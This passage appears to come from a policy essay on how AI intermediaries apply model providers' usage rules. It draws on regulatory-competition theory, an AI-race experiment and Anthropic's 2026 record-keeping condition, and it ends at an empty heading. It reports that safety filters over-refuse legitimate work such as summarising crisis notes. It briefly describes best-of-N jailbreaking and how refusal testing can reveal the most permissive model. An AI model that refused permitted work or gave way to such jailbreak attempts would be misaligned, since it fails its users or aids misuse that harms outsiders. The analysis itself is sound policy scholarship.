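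Google similarly combines a floor with pass-through. Google Cloud (2025) applies its acceptable use policy to its services generally, while Anthropic's commercial terms govern the use of Claude there, according to Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*. Google uses its own monitoring systems to check that customers follow Anthropic's terms, so an intermediary can pass on a provider's policy and still help to enforce it. For Claude on Google's cloud, the *AI Policy* of Oxen.ai, a smaller AI platform, lists Google's policies and "additionally" Anthropic's.

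Quora's consumer app Poe offers chatbots, some of them created by users, that run on many companies' models. Quora's *Usage Guidelines* warn that some of these models have additional restrictions, for instance on adult content or professional advice. Quora can delete bots or accounts that break its own policies or those of the model's developer, and ConductAtlas' *Poe Terms of Service* describes a similar power over bots. Few people are likely to read several companies' policies before choosing a chatbot, so the developers' rules on Poe probably do more to justify removals than to guide users.

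All eight intermediaries apply at least some providers' policies model by model. Six also clearly set a floor of their own rules for every model, if OpenRouter's minimal one counts, so a floor plus pass-through is the most common arrangement in this sample. None of the eight has published a strictest common policy, a lowest common denominator policy, or standard terms under which a buyer's rules take precedence.

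The sample of eight is small and not random. It contains the three big American cloud companies and several firms that publish their terms in English. The Oxen.ai and DataRobot documents list the same Google-hosted Mistral models in the same order, so one may have borrowed from the other or both may have used a template. Large customers also negotiate private contracts, where override clauses would be most likely to appear. The sample shows that pass-through is a normal way to run a catalogue, but it doesn't show what share of AI use pass-through covers.

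### The cost of blocking too much

Of these rules, a strictest common policy prohibits the most. Some of what it prohibits is useful, and some makes people safer, so it isn't necessarily the safest.

*This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, an AWS guide written by two employees for public-sector customers, describes legitimate work that involves material resembling misuse: analysts review threats, healthcare providers process notes from crisis interventions, and platforms examine reports from their users. A model might refuse to help with any of these tasks. The guide explains that safety mechanisms cannot tell malicious intent from a legitimate need. A threatening message contains the same words whether someone wants to send it or a police analyst needs to assess how serious it is.

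AWS gives no figures for how often this happens, and it has a commercial interest in helping customers find a model that works. Still, the problem is credible, since Anthropic also warns that its safeguards may block permitted requests. Refusing to summarise a crisis note prevents no harm and may delay care.

Refusals like these differ from deliberate restrictions. The guide also notes that some providers limit surveillance, predictive policing and facial recognition, and Microsoft bars US police departments from using its Azure facial recognition services. Some police forces would see those rules as obstacles to legitimate work, but for many civil liberties groups they would be the purpose of having a policy. Counting every blocked police request as a drawback would therefore be a mistake.

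A strict combination of policies wrongly blocks more legitimate requests. Suppose three providers' filters each wrongly block 2% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent. An intermediary that ran every request through all three filters would wrongly block about 6% of the legitimate ones. Under pass-through, if a user tried a legitimate request on all three models, all three would wrongly block it only about eight times in a million.

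The same arithmetic applies to harmful requests. If each filter misses 10% of them, all three together would miss 0.1%, but someone who could try each model in turn would succeed about 27% of the time. Real filters tend to react to the same words, so their mistakes are not independent and the true differences would be smaller. Strict combination still stops more misuse, and more legitimate work, than free choice of model does.

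A strictest common policy would include some rules that could reduce safety. Under AWS's published terms for Bedrock, Cohere's customers may not use its products for benchmarking, and Microsoft's terms for Mistral models prohibit testing them for vulnerabilities. A company may have commercial or security reasons for such rules. But if an intermediary applied them to every model, its customers could not check which models were accurate or which safeguards were easy to break.

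To deal with unwanted refusals, AWS instead recommends that customers find out which providers permit their use, then test those providers' models on realistic examples, recording how often each model refuses and whether small changes in wording alter the result. Some providers also grant exceptions on request. Because policies and models change, AWS suggests repeating these checks periodically.

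This is sensible advice for a hospital, and it relies on the variety that pass-through preserves. If every model on Bedrock followed the strictest provider's rules, the hospital would have no other model to switch to. But a fraudster could use much the same procedure to find the model that refuses least, ignoring what its provider permits. Pass-through treats the two alike. The intermediary can distinguish them only through its floor, and only if it knows enough about its customers.

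## When competition between rule-makers raises standards and when it lowers them

Adding a permissive model to a catalogue can lower the effective standard even if no provider changes its policy. But providers can also change their policies in response to one another. A provider that keeps losing customers to a more permissive rival may relax its rules, but if its model is in high demand, it may be able to make a whole service follow those rules. Governments face similar pressures when people and companies can move elsewhere, and researchers have studied the results since the 1950s.

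### Sorting people by the rules they prefer

Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, tried to explain how towns could find out what residents wanted. People have a reason to understate how much they value a park or a police force if their taxes depend on the answer. But if many towns offer different mixes of taxes and services, people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. A family with children can pick a town with good schools, and a golfer can pick one with a public course, without any town having to change its policies. The more towns there are, and the more they differ, the closer people come to getting what they want.

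The model assumes that people can move freely, know what each town offers, have many towns to choose from, and do not need to live near a job. It also assumes that one town's services do not affect people in other towns, and that each town has an ideal size because something, such as its beach, is limited. Finally, it assumes that towns try to attract residents when they are below that size and to lose them when they are above it.

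An aggregator meets several of these conditions better than real towns do. Switching models may only require changing one word in a program, there are hundreds to choose from, and a customer can use different models for different requests. Customers may not know the providers' policies, but they soon notice refusals. The theory therefore predicts that providers' policies will remain varied. A novelist who wants explicit scenes can use a permissive provider and a school can use a strict one, so neither provider has to copy the other.

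Tiebout's assumption that one town's services don't affect other towns is the one that fails for AI. Tiebout recognised that poor policing in one town harms its neighbours, and gave this as a reason for having state police and the FBI as well as local forces. Many prohibited uses of AI also harm outsiders. A fraudster benefits from choosing the most permissive model, but the victims have no say in the choice. Letting users sort themselves among providers is a reasonable way to settle differences of taste, such as most of those over erotic fiction for adults, but not to decide how strict the rules on fraud or malware should be.

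### The dispute over Delaware

American states revise their company law to attract or keep business, whereas the towns in Tiebout's model keep their policies fixed. A company can incorporate in any state, wherever it operates, and that state's law then governs the relationship between its managers and its shareholders. Most large public companies choose Delaware. Romano (2014) reports in *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* that incorporations brought in an average of 17% of Delaware's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, so the state has a strong interest in keeping them.

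In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that Delaware had attracted companies by favouring managers, who decide where to incorporate, over shareholders. Other states had to do the same or lose companies, and he called the result a "race for the bottom".

Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that Cary had overlooked the capital markets. If a state's law lets managers enrich themselves, investors will pay less for the shares of companies incorporated there. Those companies will pay more to raise money, and another company may buy them cheaply and replace the managers. Managers who want to keep their jobs should therefore choose the law that shareholders prefer, and states should compete to provide it.

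Cary and Winter agreed that companies choose where to incorporate based on state law, and that states adjust their laws in response. They disagreed about whether the people who choose a bad rule bear the harm it causes.

Romano sides with Winter, mainly on the evidence of eight event studies. These compare a company's share price around when it announces a move to another state with the price predicted from the wider market's movements. All eight found gains, averaging 1.28%, and five were statistically significant. Companies often move as part of a larger business plan, which could explain the gains, but an earlier study by Romano found no significant difference between moves that accompanied different kinds of plan.

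Other evidence is weaker. One study found that Delaware companies had a 5% higher market value relative to their assets than similar companies elsewhere. A second study, covering more recent years, found a 2.8% difference that was no longer significant by the end of the period. Critics also point out that a body of law can benefit shareholders overall and still contain rules that harm them.

States do copy one another. In 1985, a Delaware court held directors liable for approving a merger without enough information. Insurance for directors was already hard to get, and after the ruling states began to limit directors' liability. By 1987, 35 had done so. Lawmakers in several states said they wanted to stop local companies from moving to Delaware. Romano thinks the limits helped shareholders by making it easier to recruit good directors. The episode shows how quickly a looser rule can spread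 when rule-makers fear losing business. Looser rules have not spread as quickly among AI usage policies. OpenAI still prohibits political campaigning more than a year after Anthropic loosened its own rule.

Takeover law fits Winter's account less well. More than 40 states have passed laws that make hostile takeovers harder, often because a local company was facing one. A manager who is about to lose a job in a takeover has little reason to worry about the share price, so market discipline is weakest when it is needed. Even so, when Pennsylvania passed an unusually harsh takeover law, investors pressed companies to opt out, and most publicly traded ones did.

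The competition has recently intensified. Nevada protects managers from shareholder lawsuits more than Delaware does, and companies incorporated there correct their published accounts more often, according to research that Romano discusses. In *The race for corporate America*, Anderson (2026) counted 29 announced moves to Nevada and Texas by mid-2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025. Delaware responded in 2025 with SB 21, which made some deals involving controlling shareholders harder to challenge. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. Delaware leads the market and loosened its rules soon after well-known companies left, which looks much like what Cary described.

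Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal (2026), in *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three*, nonetheless predict a "dual-race equilibrium", in which companies with many small shareholders stay in Delaware for its experienced courts, while companies with a controlling shareholder go to Nevada or Texas. This split is closer to Tiebout's sorting than to a race to the top or the bottom.

Nobody yet knows whether the new moves harm investors. SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) examined 47 companies and found that their share prices fell by an average of 0.22% when they announced a move, which is indistinguishable from zero. The sample was too small to detect effects below about 1.1 percentage points, and the researchers had not yet verified many of the announcement dates. The study would probably have detected an average gain as large as the one in the older studies, but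 many of these companies were leaving Delaware rather than moving there.

Winter's argument applies to an AI service when a lax rule harms the customer. A hospital that sends patient records to a careless provider may suffer for it, so it has a reason to pay for stricter privacy terms. The argument mostly fails when the harm falls on outsiders. Romano notes that company law has no significant effects on people other than managers and shareholders, and treats this as a reason to leave it to the states. AI usage policies, however, exist largely to prevent harm to outsiders. A customer who wants help with fraud gains from a lax rule, and the victims can't push down a share price in response, as shareholders can.

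A provider with lax standards may still face lawsuits, investigations or damage to its reputation, as xAI did after Grok produced sexualised images of children. But that pressure comes from courts, regulators and the press, and an intermediary's customers add little to it.

### How strict rules spread

Research on how strict rules spread began with cars. In 1967 Congress prohibited states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles. California's representatives persuaded their colleagues to exempt their state, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The political scientist David Vogel, who coined the term "California effect", told Ma and Woods (2022) in *The impact of California's environmental regulations ripples across the U.S.* that the state's car rules are the best example. Carmakers could not afford to lose such a large market,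 so they built cars that met California's rules. Other states later adopted California's standards in place of the federal ones.

Vogel extended the idea to international trade in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan 2002) describes how it works. A company that wants to export to a large market with strict rules has to change its product. Once it has paid for the change, it benefits if its own government adopts the same rules, because it can then make one version for both markets. Its domestic competitors, which may not export, would then have to bear the same cost. The company may therefore join environmental campaigners in lobbying for a stricter law that it would previously have opposed.

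Something similar could happen among AI providers. A provider that already pays for identity checks or monitoring has a reason to want an intermediary to require them of every provider. Such a rule could improve safety, but it could also burden smaller competitors while doing little good. An outsider could not use the provider's motive to tell which was happening.

Vogel and Kagan also discuss two limits that the political scientist Miles Kahler identified. First, large markets do not always prefer strict rules. The United States, for example, has sometimes preferred looser financial regulation, and it can export looser rules too. Second, a company will adopt the strict rule everywhere only if the savings from having a single version exceed the extra cost of meeting that rule.

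Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, set out more exactly when one government's rules spread beyond its borders, using the European Union as the main case. In Vogel's account other governments eventually change their laws, but Bradford argues that they don't have to, because companies may find it easiest to follow European rules worldwide. This requires five conditions, which also apply, with some changes, to a provider that wants an intermediary to follow its rules.

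| Condition | For a government | For a provider |
|---|---|---|
| Market size | Companies cannot afford to lose access to its consumers | The intermediary would lose many customers without the provider's models |
| Regulatory capacity | It has the expertise and power to enforce its rules | It can detect violations and suspend customers or withdraw its models |
| Strict rules | It chooses stricter rules than other governments | It sets stricter terms than other providers |
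| Inelastic targets | It regulates people or things that cannot easily move elsewhere, such as consumers | Users cannot easily switch to another provider's model |
| Non-divisibility | Companies cannot easily follow different rules in different markets | The intermediary cannot easily apply the rule to that provider's models alone |

A provider's market size here means the business an intermediary would lose without it. OpenRouter's token rankings measure this poorly, because a customer who needs one expensive model for a few important jobs may close the whole account if that model disappears. A provider's market size is almost the same thing as the difficulty of leaving it, since its share of an intermediary's business can vanish within days if another model does the job as well. The two are separate for a government, since Europe, for example, has about 450 million residents whatever rules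 it adopts.

Providers vary greatly in their capacity to enforce their terms. Anthropic can enforce its terms on Bedrock, but a developer whose open-weight model runs on someone else's servers has almost no way to enforce its own, so its rules will probably not spread, however strict they are.

An intermediary that had to treat all its models alike could obey every provider's prohibitions by following the strictest rule on each subject, even if those rules came from different providers. A strictest common policy could therefore arise without anyone planning it. But strictness alone does not determine which rule an intermediary would adopt when requirements conflict. For example, no single rule satisfies both a provider that requires the intermediary to keep prompts for 30 days and a customer whose contract requires it to delete them at once.

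The inelasticity condition is the hardest for a provider to meet. The EU's rules on consumer products have force because Europeans do not move abroad to buy products such as phone chargers. Investors can move their money abroad much more easily, so strict rules on finance tend to spread less. Users of an aggregator can also leave easily, because the service exists to make switching between models easy. A provider can count on keeping them only for tasks that other models do badly.

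A company may find it hard, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to follow different rules in different parts of its business. At an intermediary, a contract might apply one provider's term to the customer's whole account. The service might keep the logs for all its models in one system that cannot treat them differently. Separate rules might also be possible but cost more than they are worth.

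An intermediary can usually apply each provider's rules about what a model may produce to that provider's models alone. Every request names a model, so the intermediary can attach the provider's policy to that name, and the model itself refuses what its provider trained it to refuse. This helps to explain why pass-through is so common. Rules about customers and records are harder to confine to one provider's models. An intermediary typically has one sign-up process, so a customer whose identity is checked for one model has been checked for all of them. Automatic routing also makes rules hard to separate, because software chooses the model after the user has sent the request. The service may therefore have to make sure in advance that every user and request meets the terms of the strictest model it might choose.

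Inelasticity and non-divisibility are therefore the main predictors of what happens to a strict provider's rule. The table applies only if the provider can enforce the rule.

| | The service can cheaply treat the model separately | The service cannot cheaply treat the model separately |
|---|---|---|
| Users cannot do without the model | The rule applies to that model only, and users put up with it there | The rule spreads to the whole service |
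| Users can do without the model | The rule applies to that model only, and users take prohibited requests elsewhere | The service drops the model, or the provider relaxes the rule |

The strict rule spreads in only one of the four cases. In two it applies only to one model, and in the remaining case it may disappear from the service altogether. A single provider's rules can fall into different cases. Its ban on erotic fiction might apply only to its own model, while its demand for identity checks spreads. Anthropic's retention requirement should be more likely than its content rules to change an intermediary's general practice, because it concerns records.

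These predictions would be wrong if intermediaries began to block erotic fiction on every model because one provider prohibited it, even though they could easily treat models separately. The cause would then be something other than Bradford's mechanism, possibly pressure from an outside company with power over the whole service, such as its payment processor.

None of this requires the other providers to agree, and the prediction changes when everyone must. The political scientist Arild Underdal, who studied international fisheries, proposed a "law of the least ambitious program", under which a rule that needs the consent of every important party can be no stricter than the least enthusiastic party will accept. A fishing treaty that one major fleet can block will allow roughly the catch that fleet wants.

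An intermediary that asked all its providers to sign a common usage policy would be in this position. A provider with few prohibitions could refuse to sign anything stricter, which would keep the shared policy close to the weakest provider's standard. Side payments or threats could persuade that provider to accept more, as they can in diplomacy. The intermediary could also set its own minimum standard, which providers could leave over but not veto. Whether it asks for consent or announces its terms may therefore affect the standard as much as which providers it lists.

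### What happened in other markets

Cars also provide some of the best evidence on trading up between countries. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* (Perkins and Neumayer, 2012) found that developing countries that exported more cars and parts to countries with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards at home. Vogel's mechanism predicts this pattern, but the correlation cannot show that exporters' lobbying caused it.

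California's influence is harder to find outside the car market. Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, used data from 1977 to 1994 to test whether other states followed California in how much their industries spent on reducing pollution. They found "at best a minor role for California". The difference may arise because a car sold in Los Angeles has to meet California's standard wherever it was built, while a company can run a clean factory in California and a dirtier one in another state.

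Campaigners can also spread strict practices across borders. In research that Vogel and Kagan discuss, David Sonnenfeld found that social movements, mainly in northern Europe, and government agencies were critical in changing how pulp and paper mills in Southeast Asia operated. But a multinational company can run each factory differently unless someone gives it a reason not to. A Tufts University study found many cases in which American companies' operations in developing countries protected the environment less well than their operations at home, partly because local infrastructure was inadequate.

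Online services can treat customers differently at even lower cost. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in 2018, Europe met most of Bradford's conditions, but an American website that could tell where its visitors lived could write separate terms for Europeans instead of giving everyone the new protections.

The same reasoning gives reason to doubt that a strict provider's rules will spread through a software service, because an intermediary can tell which model a customer is using even more reliably than a website can tell where a visitor lives.

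There is some evidence of a race to the bottom in labour standards. The economists Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati found that countries competed mainly by enforcing their labour laws less, rather than by weakening the laws. The effect was stronger outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But countries may have loosened enforcement at the same time for shared reasons rather than because they were competing, and a study of this kind can only partly rule that out.

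If AI providers behaved in the same way, their usage policies would stay strict while their classifiers became more lenient or they investigated fewer customers. Comparing policies would not reveal this. Safeguards and account suspensions are harder for outsiders to observe than policies, so providers could more easily loosen them without being noticed. Published tests of what models refuse would reveal some of the loosening, but some customers would use the results to find the model that refuses least.

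Most of the research on governments has found no general race to the bottom. Vogel and Kagan concluded in 2002 that "most scholars have found little support" for the claim that economic integration prevents governments from protecting their citizens. The studies they reviewed found that environmental rules had little effect on where companies locate, partly because pollution controls cost most companies too little to be worth moving for. They also reported that air quality had improved in large cities in China, Brazil and Mexico while their economies opened to trade. A later review by Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) describes other explanations scholars developed for the growth of regulation in a global economy, including trading up and the spread of rules by imitation.

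These reviews predate the GDPR and much of today's online economy. They also leave open the possibility that standards rise while competition keeps them lower than they would otherwise have been. Vogel and Kagan acknowledge that improving conditions do not rule this out, because nobody can observe the laws governments would have passed without foreign competitors. Similarly, nobody can observe whether a provider that tightens its policy would have tightened it more if customers could not switch.

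Kahler reasoned that a completed race to the bottom should leave everyone with the same low standard, so the survival of tax havens implies that the race is not over. AI providers' usage policies still differ widely on adult content, politics and military work. By the same reasoning, no race to the bottom or the top has finished among them, though one may be under way.

The evidence about governments may also be too reassuring when applied to intermediaries. In work that Vogel and Kagan discuss, Debora Spar and David Yoffie argue that companies are most likely to lower standards under four conditions: their products or main inputs are much the same everywhere, rules differ significantly between places, companies can move without abandoning much past investment, and the move itself is cheap. Few industries meet all four, because factories are expensive to build and slow to relocate.

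An aggregator comes close to meeting all of these conditions for routine tasks. Many models can draft the same email or write the same simple program, and their providers' rules differ. A customer who switches loses perhaps a few carefully tuned prompts, and the aggregator has removed most of the work of signing up with another company. For difficult tasks the models are not interchangeable, so the pressure to lower standards should be weaker. The rarity of races to the bottom among governments is therefore weak evidence that they will be rare among models offered through one aggregator.

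### Races between AI developers

Arguments about AI safety often mention a different race, in which developers cut corners to build powerful systems first. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) explained why this might happen. Thorough testing takes time and money. If being first brings a large advantage, a developer that tests thoroughly may lose to one that does not, even though both would prefer everyone to be careful. Customers cannot easily judge how safe a system is, so they may not reward the careful developer, and some of the harm from a failure falls on people who never bought the product.

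"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" identifies five conditions that make cooperation more likely. Developers trust one another, they gain a lot if everyone is careful, and they all suffer if nobody is. A developer that is careful alone loses little, and one that cheats gains little. All three authors worked at OpenAI at the time, and they present the argument as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. Being first is not always an advantage, since later entrants can learn from the leader's mistakes and copy its research. The competition may also have no end point, so that developers have to keep working to stay ahead.

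Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified version of such a race. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent played Unsafe. After five rounds, the game had a one in five chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

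A player who won or tied could still lose everything to a setback. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The best way to play depends heavily on this maximum. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, someone who always plays Unsafe can expect to earn about 109 points if the maximum risk is 10%, about 49 if it is 60%, and 12 if it is 90%. Two players who always play Safe can expect 59 each. Careful players should therefore have behaved quite differently in the three groups.

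The researchers found no significant difference in how often people played Unsafe when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, though they had predicted before collecting the data that people would play it less often at 90%. They had also expected people who took more risks in a separate gambling task to play Unsafe more often, but that prediction failed.

The clearest other pattern, across 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, was that players responded to their opponents. Among players who were level and had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe.

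The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind was associated with about one-third higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another that left out the player's first choice (p = 0.113). When a player had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. The data better support the conclusion that people copy an unsafe rival than that falling behind drives unsafe development.

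Even that conclusion is tentative, because the researchers found the pattern only after their original predictions had failed. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much less often people would have played Unsafe without one. Strangers playing for small sums are also a poor substitute for company boards. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that one developer's carelessness encourages another's, even when both face a high risk of losing what they win.

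Competition inside an intermediary differs from this race in what a company gains by being less strict. A developer that skips safety tests can release its next model sooner. A provider that permits erotic fiction or exploit code gains some traffic and revenue, but this speeds up its next model only to the extent that the money pays for research. The pressure to loosen usage policies should therefore depend on how much customers will pay for prohibited uses, which may be very little for many of those uses.

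Players in the experiment risked only their own points, yet they often played Unsafe. A permissive usage policy mainly endangers outsiders, so a provider has even less reason than those players to be cautious unless a court or regulator makes it pay for the harm.

In a developer race, safety gets worse only when a developer decides to cut corners. When an intermediary offers several models, customers can also switch between them, which weakens a strict provider's reasons for keeping a rule. If customers can get the same phishing email from another model, refusing to write it prevents little harm and still loses the provider business. A provider that drops the rule can argue, sometimes correctly, that it has made no difference. But if every strict provider reasons this way and drops the rule, the remaining models will still permit the same thing after an intermediary or a regulator removes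 the permissive one.

Askell and colleagues describe developers who have nobody in charge and must build enough trust to restrain themselves together. An intermediary can instead set a minimum safety standard on its own authority, so that no provider on its service can attract customers by going below it. But customers who dislike the standard can use another intermediary, and the competition between providers then becomes competition between intermediaries.

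## When a provider's strict condition follows its model to every platform

A rule about keeping records should be harder for an intermediary to limit to one provider's models than a rule about what a model may write. Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 tested this. Anthropic would let businesses use the model, on its own service or any partner's, only if every prompt and answer was stored for 30 days. Many of the customers most affected objected, and by September Anthropic had agreed to let them hold the records themselves.

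### Why Anthropic wanted the records

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5, which has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos 5.

Anthropic thought the model was capable enough that checking each request separately would miss some serious misuse. It gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping the safeguards will miss one. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also look harmless until software compares many requests, which a classifier cannot do if it scores each exchange and then discards it.

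The condition changed nothing for consumers or most businesses, because Anthropic already kept their conversations for a time. But organisations with zero data retention had to give it up wherever they used Fable 5. Under the June terms, set out in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, a small group of approved reviewers could read a conversation if automated systems flagged it for potential serious harm. Anthropic deleted the records after 30 days unless they were part of a safety investigation or the law required it to keep them. Anthropic's general policy allowed it to keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

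### How the platforms applied the condition

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered the model on these terms, but they attached the condition to different parts of a customer's account.

On Google's cloud, customers had to turn on retention, and Google held the data. On Microsoft Foundry, the retention setting covers a whole Azure subscription, which Microsoft uses to group and bill a customer's services. A company with zero data retention therefore had to open a separate subscription to use Fable 5. Anthropic's developer platform sets retention for each workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account.

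Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models under the condition, rules out zero data retention in any workspace or Azure subscription where people can use one of them. Other Claude models in the same workspace or subscription apparently lose zero data retention too, but customers could limit this by opening a second workspace or subscription.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant from a Microsoft subsidiary, offers models from several providers. When GitHub (2026) added Fable 5 on June 9, it left the model off by default for business customers. An administrator had to enable it, and GitHub treated doing so as acceptance of the retention requirement. The new condition did not affect Copilot's other Claude models, which kept zero data retention, or GitHub's zero data retention agreement with OpenAI.

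GitHub chose to run its own filters for harmful content on every provider's models; no provider required it to. In this product, the content rule therefore applies to all models, while the record-keeping rule applies to only one. One might expect the reverse, given how easily each rule can be separated.

Amazon changed its practice the most. Until June, model providers never saw what customers sent through Bedrock. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reports that, from launch, customers could use Fable 5 only if they agreed to share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Anthropic would keep this data for 30 days and could have people review it. AWS warned customers that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary".

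Anthropic's page had told Bedrock customers that retained data would stay in their AWS environment. Anthropic seems to have written that before the launch, so the arrangement may have changed late. Either way, customers had two conflicting accounts of who would hold their data.

### Bedrock's retention settings, step by step

AWS's *Data retention* explains how a model on Bedrock can now require records that other models do not. This edition covers the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud for European customers, and AWS warns that features may vary by region.

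A customer chooses one of four settings, in order from least to most permissive:

1. `none`: AWS does not store prompts or outputs, or share them with the provider.
2. `default`: the model's own retention policy applies. AWS may keep data to detect abuse, but the provider does not receive it.
3. `aws_review`: AWS may keep the data, and its staff may review it if the model's provider requires human review.
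4. `provider_data_share`: the customer permits AWS to share data with the provider. AWS now calls this a legacy setting and no longer shares anything under it.

The customer can set this for a whole account in one region or, through one of Bedrock's two main interfaces, for a single project. For each request, Bedrock uses the project's setting if there is one, otherwise the account's, and if the customer has set neither, the model's default. It then checks whether that setting meets the model's minimum. Fable 5 requires at least `aws_review`, so Bedrock rejects requests made under `none` or `default` with an error.

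Suppose a hospital sets its account to `none` but one research project to `aws_review`. The researchers can use Fable 5, and AWS keeps their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. A doctor who tries Fable 5 outside that project gets an error. If the researchers switch to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that accepts `none`, AWS does not keep their data for review, even though the project's setting would permit it.

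The customer's setting limits what data AWS may keep, but the model's own requirement determines what AWS actually keeps. Choosing a looser setting to use Fable 5 therefore does not make other models retain data, so Anthropic's strict condition did not spread to them.

A company that moves from `none` to a looser setting may lose an automatic protection. Under `none`, Bedrock won't save conversations for an application's later use, but under `default`, one interface saves them unless the developer opts out. This storage is for the customer's convenience and is unrelated to Anthropic's condition.

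The customer's permission also extends to later models. Customers who had chosen a permissive enough setting for Fable 5 did not have to change it for Fable 5.1. If another provider began to require human review by AWS, these customers would already have allowed it.

A company can prevent this by barring its staff from choosing any setting except `none`, which also makes Fable 5 unavailable to them. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, published instructions for doing so, with exceptions for approved uses. He criticised AWS for promoting the model much more prominently than the control that could block it. AWS also released the retention settings at the same time as the model, which left security teams no time to prepare.

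### Customers' objections and OpenAI's offer

Many of the objections concerned legal obligations. Under the June terms, Anthropic also handled Bedrock customers' data. A regulated business might have to amend its contracts, update its list of data processors and reconsider its legal basis for using the model. American healthcare organisations need a specific agreement with any company that handles patient data for them. Many had one with AWS, but it was unclear whether they would need another with Anthropic. Farris argued that Bedrock had been valuable because it stood between customers and model providers, and that AWS had given up that role.

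Microsoft's response suggests a wider backlash. The company offered Fable 5 to its customers but limited its own employees' use of the model while its lawyers studied the retention terms, Reuters reported on June 10, citing The Verge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private questions. InfoQ also quotes a German Reddit user who called the requirement a "deal breaker", though one user's comment is thin evidence of how most companies reacted.

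*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number. The early reaction is also hard to measure because Anthropic withdrew the model three days after launch under a US government directive.

In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic described data retention as essential for detecting sophisticated attacks but warned that requiring it posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)".

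OpenAI did not follow suit, and on August 19 it promised to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system in which automated software would look for patterns across related interactions while the text stayed on the customer's infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controlled.

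If the software found a problem, OpenAI would receive only the problem's category and severity. The customer would receive the full alert and could share more with OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision. Images flagged as possible child abuse material are an exception. OpenAI keeps them for manual review because US law requires it to report apparent cases.

OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical paper in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until OpenAI did so, outsiders could not check whether the system could trace patterns without anyone at the company reading the text.

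A day after OpenAI's announcement, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its condition. Anthropic had already been working with customers on an alternative. Eight members of a financial-sector security group had spent months helping to design it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI's announcement therefore came too late to have prompted that work. The prospect of losing customers to a rival could still have influenced Anthropic, since Anthropic named that danger in its own risk report.

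### How the records moved to the customer

On September 1, Anthropic announced its alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), alongside Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can keep the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems search recent traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as stolen credentials or attempts to develop cyberattack or biological capabilities. They send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider charges for the storage.

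Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers and its cloud partners. The customers generally accepted the security argument for keeping records, but many in regulated industries found it difficult to let another company hold them. Some also had rules about who could see legally privileged documents or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own trained staff to review any alerts.

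EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention in the meantime. GitHub (2026) offered this exemption to eligible Copilot customers until the end of the year, after which they would need EFS.

AWS also took over the human review of Bedrock traffic from Anthropic, although its documentation doesn't give the date. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, also from the European Sovereign Cloud edition, AWS keeps all Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days and checks it automatically. AWS staff may review anything that a classifier flags, but Anthropic doesn't receive the data. So even customers who weren't eligible for EFS no longer had to let their data leave AWS.

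| Arrangement on Bedrock | Where the records are | Who can review flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Launch in June 2026 | With Anthropic for 30 days | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Later standard arrangement | With AWS for up to 30 days | AWS staff |
| Temporary exemption for eligible customers | Nobody keeps them | Nobody |
| EFS | In the customer's own cloud storage | The customer's staff |

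### The position in December 2026

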